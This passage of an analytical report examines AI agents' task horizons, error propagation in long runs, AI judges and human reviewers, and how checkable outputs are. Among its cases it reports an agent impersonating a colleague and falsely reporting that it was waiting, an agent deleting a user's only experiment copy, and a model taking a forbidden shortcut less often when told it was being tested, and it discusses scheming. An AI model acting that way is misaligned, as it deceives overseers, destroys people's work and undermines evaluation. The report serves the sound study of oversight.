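OpenAI had explained its method in September, in an earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026). An AI classifier read the record of each session, estimated how long a person would need for the task and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excluded many of the tasks that are hardest to check, so the published success rates mostly cover work that is easier to check. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. An agent that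 succeeds after a researcher corrects it is still useful, but its success is a poor guide to what it would have done alone.

Google has published comparable internal data in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used both companies' figures to estimate how benchmarks compare with real work. The ratios of 33 and 41 from the previous section imply benchmark-based 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six hours for Google's, compared with 16 minutes and nine minutes on internal tasks. Naam argues that benchmarks favor well-defined tasks over messy real work, and that forecasts based on them therefore overstate what AI can do and how quickly it is improving.

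One weakness of this comparison is that the benchmark horizons are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. Naam estimated the METR horizon that corresponds to a given score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The result also depends heavily on which models are compared. When Naam replaced the models covered by the companies' data with the best models available on September 1, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours and the ratios were 133 and 177. For Google, the change in benchmark horizon alone made the gap about four times as large. For OpenAI, the benchmark horizon only tripled, and the rest of the increase came from using an internal horizon of about 12 minutes instead of 16.

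Researchers also select the tasks they delegate, and this could bias the results in either direction. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the internal figures overstate the AI's ability. If they quickly do the easy parts by hand and delegate whatever they are stuck on, the figures understate it. They may also delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, so the success rate within each length range could stay level even while the agents were getting much better.

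METR builds its tasks to be solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to do something impossible, such as making a bad idea work or finishing a job that needs access the agent does not have. Even a small share of such requests greatly shortens the 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). With a steepness of 0.6, that makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than if every task were possible, but the 50% horizon only about 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

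Staff members' familiarity with their own code could account for a further factor of 5 to 18, as explained earlier. Combined with a 15% share of impossible tasks, that would produce a gap of 25 to 90 times, a range that includes Naam's 33 and 41. The ratios alone therefore cannot show how much worse AI gets at a solvable task of fixed length when the task comes from a real workplace. Real work could still be harder for AI than benchmark work, since nobody has published the share of impossible tasks.

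OpenAI's figures also leave some doubt about the slow growth that Naam describes. If the steepness is 0.6, the rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon, or one every four to five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run average of seven. The 80% horizon could still have grown more slowly if some tasks are impossible, because they limit the success rate, and that limit matters more at 80% than near 50%.

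Task length also seems to predict success less well in OpenAI's work than on METR's suite. A curve that passes through 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at about three hours has a steepness of only 0.45. That figure rests on just two points, one of which is Naam's estimate. But one would expect a flatter curve if delegated tasks of the same length differ greatly in other ways.

### Lengthening tasks in four areas

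Long tasks may differ from short ones in many ways besides length, which makes comparing them difficult. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this by starting with short tasks and extending them. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both since superseded by much stronger models, and collected more than 3,100 records of agents at work.

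Wang and colleagues measured length by the smallest number of useful actions that an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. An agent that flails through 50 actions on this task has still attempted only an eight-action task. For operating systems and databases, the researchers inserted extra steps that the agent could not skip, such as a permission check or another filter on the data. For websites and robots, they joined several separate tasks into one. The length of a combined task is

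$$H_{\text{combined}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H_i + \varepsilon$$

where *H<sub>i</sub>* is the length of each of the *k* original tasks and ε counts any actions needed to switch between them or to check that one has not disturbed another.

Success fell in all four areas as tasks became longer. It tended to stay steady or decline gradually at first and then drop sharply, until the agents failed nearly every time. The sharp drop came after very few extensions for agents on websites, while success on operating systems and databases stayed moderate until later. Robots got steeply worse from the start. In every area except robots, the gap between the two models shrank after the drop because both were failing.

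Length hurts performance everywhere, but the point of failure differs between areas, which seems to support both views. However, the study cannot show how much of that difference comes from the area and how much from the way the tasks were lengthened. Wang and colleagues combined whole tasks in the two areas where agents failed early, but inserted steps into tasks in the two where agents lasted longer. Combining tasks is a much larger change. If an agent succeeds at 60% of single tasks and the results are independent, it will complete both of two tasks 36% of the time, all of three 22%, and all of four 13%. Adding one permission check to a task lowers the success rate far less.

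The kinds of failure did recur across areas. Wang and colleagues used an AI judge to sort the failed runs into seven categories, and found that poor planning and forgotten instructions accounted for a substantial share in every area. In one of their database examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables, and much later the agent proposes deleting an index on them. On 40 runs, the judge agreed well with a human annotator, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed less well with each other, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the categories are not very sharp.

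### Comparing the two spreads

Some of these gaps are ratios of horizons and others are differences in success rates. To put them on one scale, take two success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> on tasks of equal length. Under METR's curve, the ratio of the corresponding horizons is

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \left(\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}\right)^{\ln 2/b}$$

OpenAI's 79% on training-run checks and 25% on complex inference code correspond to a 16-fold difference in horizon if *b* is 0.6, and a 42-fold difference if *b* is 0.45. If an AI passes a project's tests on 80% of tasks but maintainers reject half of the changes that pass, its success rate drops to 40%. With *b* at 0.6, its horizon is then about one-eighth as long.

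| What changes | Approximate gap in horizon |
|---|---|
| Subject: software, science questions or contest mathematics, all text-based with automatic scoring (2025) | Up to 4-fold |
| Way of working: those text-based tasks or visual computer use (2025) | 40- to 100-fold |
| Kind of task within OpenAI's research: training-run checks or complex inference code (2026) | 16- to 42-fold |
| Scoring of the same code: automatic tests or maintainers' decisions, with 80% passing the tests | 8-fold |
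| Source of tasks: benchmarks or companies' own work, at 80% success (2026) | 33- to 41-fold |

On these figures, AI performance varies more within AI research than it does between programming, science questions and contest mathematics. This counts against one assumption behind the subject-by-subject view, that AI surpasses a subject's specialists at a more or less definite time. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were reliable enough at one part of AI research for researchers to delegate most of that work, but they failed at three-quarters of another part.

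The comparison is less decisive than it looks in the table, because the gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of categories. Suppose that 20 kinds of task within one subject vary as much as four subjects do, with the same standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. If both follow a normal distribution on that scale, the gap between the highest and lowest will on average be about 1.8 times as wide for the 20 kinds of task as for the four subjects. A fourfold gap between subjects would then correspond to a 12-fold gap between kinds of task, even though the two vary equally. Journalists tend to report the most striking results, so OpenAI's 79% and 25% may well be near the extremes of a longer list. Its training-run checks may also be shorter than its inference tasks, in which case length explains some of the 16-fold difference.

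The fourfold figure for subjects could also be too low, because it comes from a few subjects in which AI companies have invested heavily and where answers are easy to score. Adding nursing or management would probably widen the range, but those jobs also involve more physical work, more dealing with people and fewer clear answers, so the wider range would reflect both the subject and the kind of task. The evidence on holistic scoring is also limited. The comparisons of tests with maintainers' decisions all come from software, so they cannot show whether a lawyer would reject the same share of AI-written contracts that had passed a checklist.

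A low success rate can also be a sign that oversight is working. AI-written code scores low under holistic scoring because maintainers notice faults that the automatic tests miss. The maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and their review was more effective oversight than the tests were.

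## Why does a longer task make the reviewer's job harder?

A maintainer can read a change to a few files from beginning to end, but an agent that does a week's worth of human work leaves a record of hundreds or thousands of actions, and few reviewers have time to read them all. A longer task also has more steps at which something can go wrong. Later steps build on earlier mistakes, so a long stretch of the record can look consistent while depending on something false. The finished product often shows no sign of the step that went wrong.

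### How the chance of failure grows

The simplest account of why long tasks fail treats every minute of a task as equally risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays like a radioactive element:

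$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T}$$

Here *t* is the task length and *T* is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord explained this by treating a task as a chain of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, which would also mean that agents seldom recover from their mistakes.

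The model predicts that the 80% horizon is log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.8), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's 2025 data put it lower, at between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in favor of a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. The 80% horizon is 0.32<sup>1/*k*</sup> times the 50% horizon, so when *k* is 0.7, it is a fifth as long. In the analysis that persuaded Ord, *k* was about 0.6 for most AI systems and 0.37 for people.

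The table applies the three curves to the agent from the earlier example, whose 50% horizon was ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | Success at 20 hours | Success at 40 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 25% | 6% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.7 | 2 hours | 32% | 16% | 1.4 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve | 2 hours | 35% | 23% | 3 minutes |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's results about equally well. They are close together in the middle of the range, where most of the data are, but differ more for very short and very long tasks. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

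### Changing risk, or different tasks?

The average success curve can flatten as tasks get longer even if the risk of failure stays constant during each task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard in every task, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and 16 hours for the other half. It succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 73% success rate at one hour would imply only 8% at eight hours. The average curve flattens because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Someone who saw only that curve would wrongly infer that the agent becomes safer as it works. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

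Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a single success curve cannot settle the matter. If the curve is shallow enough, as METR's is for many models, then a constant, falling or rising hazard within each task could all have produced it, given suitable differences between tasks. Repeated runs can separate these cases. Let *P*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) be the chance that two attempts at the same task of length *t* both succeed. In Zhao's model,

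$$P_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

With a constant hazard, two attempts at a one-hour task together carry as much risk as one attempt at an equally hard two-hour task. In the example above, both numbers are 58%. If the hazard falls during a task, succeeding at both one-hour attempts is less likely than succeeding at the two-hour task, and if the hazard rises, it is more likely.

Zhao applied the test to METR's published runs and found no model for which the data clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the results pointed to a rising one. On the newer suite, the result depended on where the human times came from, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. The test also assumes that attempts at a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could be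 read two ways, because difficulty for AI might grow faster than human time. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to tell the two readings apart.

Knowing how the risk varies would help a reviewer who cannot read everything. If it rises during a run, the last part deserves the most attention, and if it falls, the first part does. If it varies mostly between tasks, the reviewer would do better to pick out the risky tasks and read those runs in full.

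### What length does to a reviewer's results

Suppose that each step of a run has a 1% chance of containing a decisive error, meaning one that ruins the result, and that a reviewer who reads every step catches 80% of these errors. Each step then has a 0.2% chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses. Over *n* steps, the chance that at least one such error remains is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.2)^n$$

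If each step independently has a 1% chance of containing an error and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the chance that at least one error gets past the reviewer is about 2% for a run of 10 steps and 18% for a run of 100. To get a 100-step run down to 2%, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of errors.

The detection rate for whole runs hides this problem because it can rise while the work a reviewer approves gets worse, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. If the reviewer rejects any run in which they catch an error, they reject 81% of flawed 10-step runs and 87% of flawed 100-step runs. The rate rises because a long flawed run often contains several errors, which gives the reviewer more chances to notice one. But 63% of the 100-step runs are flawed, compared with 10% of the 10-step runs, so the flawed share of accepted work still rises from 2% to 18%.

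The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, that the reviewer misses them independently and that the 80% catch rate holds at any length. Real errors tend to come in bursts. If the average is still one error per 100 steps but errors come five at a time, only 18% of 100-step runs contain any errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of bursts, about 4% of runs still contain an undetected one, so the original estimate of 18% for undetected errors would be too pessimistic.

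Whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors matters most when someone adds a second reviewer. If their misses are independent, both reviewers would miss only 4% of errors, which cuts the 18% to about 4%. If they have the same blind spots, the second reviewer catches no additional errors and the figure stays at 18%.

The assumption that a reviewer always catches 80% of errors is the hardest to defend. If a reviewer catches only half the errors in 100-step runs, 39% of those runs still contain an undetected error. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent's work may not apply to another's. A rate measured on short runs may also not apply to long ones.

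### Errors carried forward

The best evidence of how errors spread comes from Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use (through a text terminal) and bioinformatics. In software runs, a step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Later in a run, a larger share of mistakes resulted from earlier ones. AI judges classified 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third.

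*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Each report would be reasonable if Alex had received the question. A reviewer who starts reading at turn 50 sees an agent waiting for an answer, and has to go back to the beginning to find out that none is coming.

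The same study used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the fault entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom came much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but the agents usually did nothing about it. Reviewers therefore often have the information they need, but to use it they have to connect two passages that may be dozens of steps apart.

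A long record also contains many mistakes that do not matter. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 381 errors in 50 failed runs, but only one error per run was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. Longer runs had more harmless errors, and a reviewer who stops at every error will spend most of their time on them.

### Finding the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of their runs into a benchmark called Traverse, to test whether AI judges can find where a run goes wrong. Runs have up to 200 steps, with an average of around 30 for software and computer use and about 10 for bioinformatics. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, with AI suggestions that they had been told to verify. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 on whether there was a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. Six AI judges then read the same runs, and each named the step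 with the first mistake or answered that there was none.

Rahman and colleagues scored the yes-or-no part of this answer with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of rejections that were justified. The best judge scored 88% on computer use, but three-quarters of those runs contained a mistake, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored 86%. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed runs rejected and the share of good runs accepted, because a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. It can be calculated from the published figures.

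| Area | Average steps in flawed runs | First mistake found exactly, best judge | Balanced accuracy, best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | 12 | 63% | 84% |
| Software engineering | 28 | 27% | 64% |
| Computer use | 35 | 32% | 71% |

Rahman and colleagues concluded from F1 scores that longer runs make it harder to find the exact mistake but not to tell whether the run failed. Measured by balanced accuracy, however, the judges did better at both on the short bioinformatics runs. Part of the gap in exact matches arises because a longer run has more places to guess wrong. But GPT-5.5's guesses also missed by a larger fraction of the run in software, about 25% of its length compared with 13% in bioinformatics.

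None of this proves that length is the cause, because the short runs also come from a different subject and only 38 of them were flawed. Rahman and colleagues state that accuracy also falls with length within each area, but their paper has a placeholder in place of the supporting figure.

Other experiments compare short and long runs within one benchmark. *DeFA* (2026) describes a method that traces a failure to its source by following the dependencies between steps. On one set of failed runs, the method found the exact step 46% of the time when runs had 11 to 32 steps and 17% of the time when they had 33 to 130. It did better than every other method at every length. In *TRAJDEBUG*, the average accuracy of seven models fell as runs got longer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) had judges choose the better of two runs. Their accuracy was fairly stable for records under 4,000 tokens (words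 or pieces of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The judges also often missed a safety violation at the end of a run when it followed a long series of harmless turns.

Longer runs within a benchmark probably come from harder tasks, so these studies don't fully isolate the effect of length either. Still, because their results agree, the decline on Traverse is unlikely to come only from differences between subjects.

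Judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite kinds of mistakes. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 rejected 82% of the flawed runs but also 55% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 32% of the flawed runs and 17% of the good ones. About half of all the runs were flawed, compared with 29% of those GPT-5.5 accepted and 46% of those Opus accepted, so review by Opus was only slightly better than no review.

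Some of this weakness comes from a lack of training. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model far smaller than the six judges, on labeled software and computer-use runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than they did. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, 90% of the attempts it chose succeeded, compared with 82% for a single attempt by a leading agent.

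People with enough time can evidently find many of these mistakes, because the judges are scored against human labels. But people find the work hard too. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps by tool-using agents. In a pilot, the experts agreed less often on the more complex runs, so Fan and colleagues gave them AI-written labels to consult, along with official solutions, which reviewers of new work don't have.

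### Evidence missing from the finished work

In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct by itself. Successful runs can also hide damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. The run counted as a success because the agent built the project, and a reviewer who inspected only the project would not learn about the deletion.

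Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*, built a test around work that looks complete but is not what the user asked for. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. A recording counts as a success when matched with its own instruction and as a failure when matched with the other instruction in the pair. In one recording, the finished logo contains a pentagon, but the swapped instruction asks for a triangle. The later recoloring and exporting are done properly, so the shape is the only sign of failure. The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median of 121 steps.

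Eleven AI models acted as judges, either receiving the whole record at once or using tools to look through it. On the 528 hardest items, GPT-5.5 with tools did best, with a balanced accuracy of 81%. It wrongly accepted 10% of the failures and wrongly rejected 28% of the successes. Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole record at once, came close with 78%, but it wrongly accepted 38% of the failures and wrongly rejected 6% of the successes. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12 points and lowered Qwen's by seven.

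Lù and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge sees less of the record. A judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49%, no better than chance. Balanced accuracy was 58% with the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots. On these tasks, the end result alone was useless, and the judge needed evidence from the middle of the recording.

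AgentHorizon gives less evidence about length itself. Lù and colleagues do not report accuracy by number of steps, and their hard and easy items are about equally long, with medians of 122 and 118 steps. The best judge scored 96% on the easy items, so a judge can handle a hundred-step record when the mismatch is plain enough. The recordings average only about 12 minutes, so the tasks are short in human time. The failures are near misses by people, which may differ from the loops and crashes of real agents.

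Careful human review of the benchmark took a little over three hours per recording, according to the company that supplied the annotators. That is more than 15 times the length of the average recording. The time included several passes and the work of preparing a dataset, so ordinary review would be quicker. Even after this review, Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of the 850 supposedly successful recordings because reviewers had doubts they could not resolve.

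### Splitting long work into short pieces

An obvious reply is that reviewers can split a long task into parts. If they can check ten steps well, they can check a hundred by taking ten at a time.

An experiment in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how well checking each step can work. Mohammadi took correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it rejected the original, correct runs exactly as often because it was reading the same text. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of these faults and rejected none of the 100 correct runs.

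Splitting a long run into parts helps only if the reviewer catches a larger share of errors in a short part than in the full record. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses an error in 2% of the ten-step parts, so ten such parts together still have an 18% chance of containing at least one undetected error. The studies of length suggest that AI judges would catch a larger share in shorter parts. If splitting a 100-step run raised the share caught from 50% to 80%, the chance of an undetected error would fall from 39% to 18%, still far above the 2% for a ten-step run.

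Splitting the run into steps was also ideal for finding Mohammadi's faults, since each was in a single step of a scripted run. Splitting is least suited to the longest tasks on METR's scale, because by METR's definition they do not divide easily into independent pieces.

Splitting works badly when one piece depends on another. The person who checks the recoloring of the logo will approve it, because the pentagon is the right color. To catch the error, someone also has to check that each piece received the right input, and that the assumptions behind one piece hold in the others. The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of pieces. Ten pieces form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Most pairs in a real project are unrelated, but a reviewer needs to understand the whole project to know which ones are related. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before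 a judge, is one attempt to direct the reviewer to the step that matters.

Some faults only show up when the pieces of a task are read together. In about 43% of the runs that failed, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, but a series of weak, individually defensible choices that gradually led to failure. The contract in the earlier table has a similar problem, because the clause that caps liability and the clause that defines its terms can each look normal when read alone. If developers trained an AI on the approval of reviewers who each saw one piece, the errors most likely to survive would be those that involve more than one piece.

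Where a long task is divided matters as much as how finely it is divided. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake, compared with 19% for computer-use agents. The software agents were less likely to notice their mistakes, but tests exposed the errors and confirmed the repairs. Rahman and colleagues consider this contrast preliminary. If it holds up, the best place to divide a long task is wherever a reliable test that is easy to run can show that all the work so far is correct.

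## What makes an output checkable?

A test can show that the work done so far on a long job is correct, but only if somebody can write the test. Writing one is easy for some outputs, but nobody knows how to do it for others.

### Checking and producing

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who looks for them by trying each prime in turn will fail 22 times before finding that 83 works, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. Similarly, solving a sudoku may involve trying many combinations, but checking the finished grid only requires going through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

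In both cases the producer has to search and the reviewer does not. Suppose that each attempt costs *g* to make and *v* to check, and has a chance *q* of being right. Someone who keeps trying until an attempt passes will spend, on average,

$$\frac{g+v}{q}$$

The reviewer only has to check the finished answer, which takes *v*. If one attempt in a hundred works, producing the answer takes more than a hundred times as much work as checking it. Most of this advantage disappears when producing the answer doesn't require a search. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer often takes as much work as finding it.

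Some outputs take more work to check than to propose. Wei points out that checking the factual claims in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can suggest a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In these cases *g* is small and *v* is large. A careful writer does much of the checking by looking up each fact, but an AI system that skips this step leaves all of it to the reviewer. If an essay makes 30 claims and each takes ten minutes to check, the reviewer needs five hours to approve it, though one false claim may be enough to reject it sooner.

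A research plan, like a diet, is harder to check than a sudoku solution. The most direct test is to carry the plan out, and even that does not show how the rejected plans would have turned out.

The difficulty of a check also depends on what the reviewer needs to know. Checking the rows, columns and boxes shows that a grid solves the sudoku, but ruling out other solutions takes a new search. Wei says that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, although building one takes engineers years. A layperson can see whether the site posts a photo, but that does not show whether it stores passwords safely, which anyone deciding whether to launch the site also needs to know.

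People can make outputs easier to check by preparing the check in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check an answer to a contest problem, and a good set of tests can replace a tedious reading of code. Writing the key or the tests takes work, which is most worthwhile when many outputs need the same check. Preparation is therefore better suited to AI training, where a model may attempt a problem thousands of times, than to a law firm that needs one contract.

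### Wei's criteria

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on. Here they are, applied to two of Wei's own examples.

| Criterion | Final answer to a contest mathematics problem | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people weigh health and enjoyment differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes, with an answer key | No, it takes years |
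| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Hardly, since each diet needs its own trial |
| Low noise: the result closely tracks quality | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No, since people do not stick to diets |
| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | No, each answer is right or wrong | In principle, since health effects come in degrees |

Objective truth and low noise make a check reliable, while speed and scale reduce the effort it takes. Continuous reward matters mainly for training, because a reviewer deciding whether to use one answer only needs to know whether it is good enough.

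From this list Wei derives "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check. Wei reasons that a task can be used for reinforcement learning if its outputs can be checked automatically, and that quick, reliable checks let a model learn from a huge number of attempts. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and keeps improving on them. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size.

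"Proportional" cannot be meant literally, since neither quantity has a unit. The testable claim is that AI improves faster at solvable tasks when they are easier to check. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties in the table would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so AI could be improving just as fast at hard-to-check work without the benchmarks showing it.

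### Skills that improved without cheap checks

AI systems have become good at writing, although no program can reliably tell good prose from bad. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to training on human feedback and on AI systems' critiques of their own work. People can judge writing reliably enough to provide a useful training signal. Writing is therefore a counterexample to Wei's claim only if a check has to be automatic or take only seconds.

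Mathematical proofs are a less obvious case. The International Mathematical Olympiad asks for written proofs, which people grade. OpenAI reached gold-medal level there in July 2025, scoring 35 out of 42 with a general-purpose reasoning model. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that using AI to translate ordinary proofs into a form a computer can check became practical only in 2026. Quick automatic checks of written proofs therefore probably contributed little to that score, although the model may have learned a lot from problems with known final answers. OpenAI still used human judgement when it later submitted proofs to First Proof, a set of research-level problems, with people choosing the best of a few attempts for some problems.

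Language models also learn many skills by predicting text, before anyone trains them on particular tasks. Each prediction can be checked exactly, because the next word is already in the text. Nobody checks during this training whether the model can explain a joke or summarize a novel, yet it learns to do both. This limits Wei's claim more than the example of writing does, because it shows that a model can learn a skill without feedback on that skill, provided the skill is close enough to something checkable.

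Other evidence favors Wei. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, despite spending much of their scalable oversight research on them in 2025. They did not know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for did not benefit from reasoning. If so, the failure may be due more to the tasks available for experiments than to fuzzy work in general.

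Leike also reports that every Claude model since Sonnet 3.7 had been good enough to pass the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming. Brainstorming is a fuzzy task, but the interviewers evidently felt able to grade it. Models did badly on the two judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, which is closer to what Wei would predict.

These cases support a weaker claim than Wei's. AI improves when it gets reliable feedback on a task or a similar one, and that feedback can come from a person or a program.

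### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Leike proposed the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks in 2024, and Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute build on it. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most work is somewhere between the two.

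Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. It is hard to specify which patterns of pixels show a bus, but almost anyone can see whether a picture contains one. Oversight therefore does not fail just because a task lacks a precise test. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise only if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

The word "systematically" matters because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If nine reviewers are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 27% of the time, so adding reviewers makes the result worse. Polling more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the widespread belief that light traveled through a medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues note that it took an experiment in 1887 and special relativity in 1905 to change physicists'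 minds.

Bowkis and colleagues emphasize two hard-to-supervise tasks, both from AI safety research. The first is judging what a proxy measurement shows. Developers cannot safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in tests. Deciding what the test score shows about the AI's behavior elsewhere is a fuzzy task, even though scoring the test may be a crisp one.

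In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even if the rates were exact, a reviewer would still have to decide which one better predicts what Fable 5.2 does in ordinary use. If the model sometimes infers that it is being tested without being told, even 34% could be too low.

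The second task is combining correlated evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose the chance of scheming seemed to be 50% beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they shift the odds by a combined factor of 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming drops to about 0.1%.

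Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers show nothing in that case, the chance of scheming is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.05$$

or 5%, about 50 times the earlier figure. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes and still be far too confident. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are unknown to everyone involved.

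Work that looks easy to check can also involve fuzzy judgements. For example, an AI agent testing another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Those choices affect what the final numbers mean, even if the agent counts everything correctly.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics is about as close to fully checkable as any subject gets, but checkability varies widely even there. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three after finding a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

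About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. This is weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three were withdrawn over the same mistake. If mistakes were equally common in both groups, that mistake would have had a 55% chance of occurring in a manuscript without code.

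The better argument for Lean is that it checks proofs exhaustively against the basic rules of logic, which, as Hales explains, is what makes a proof formal. If a sign error breaks an argument, some step does not follow from the ones before it, and the proof fails the check.

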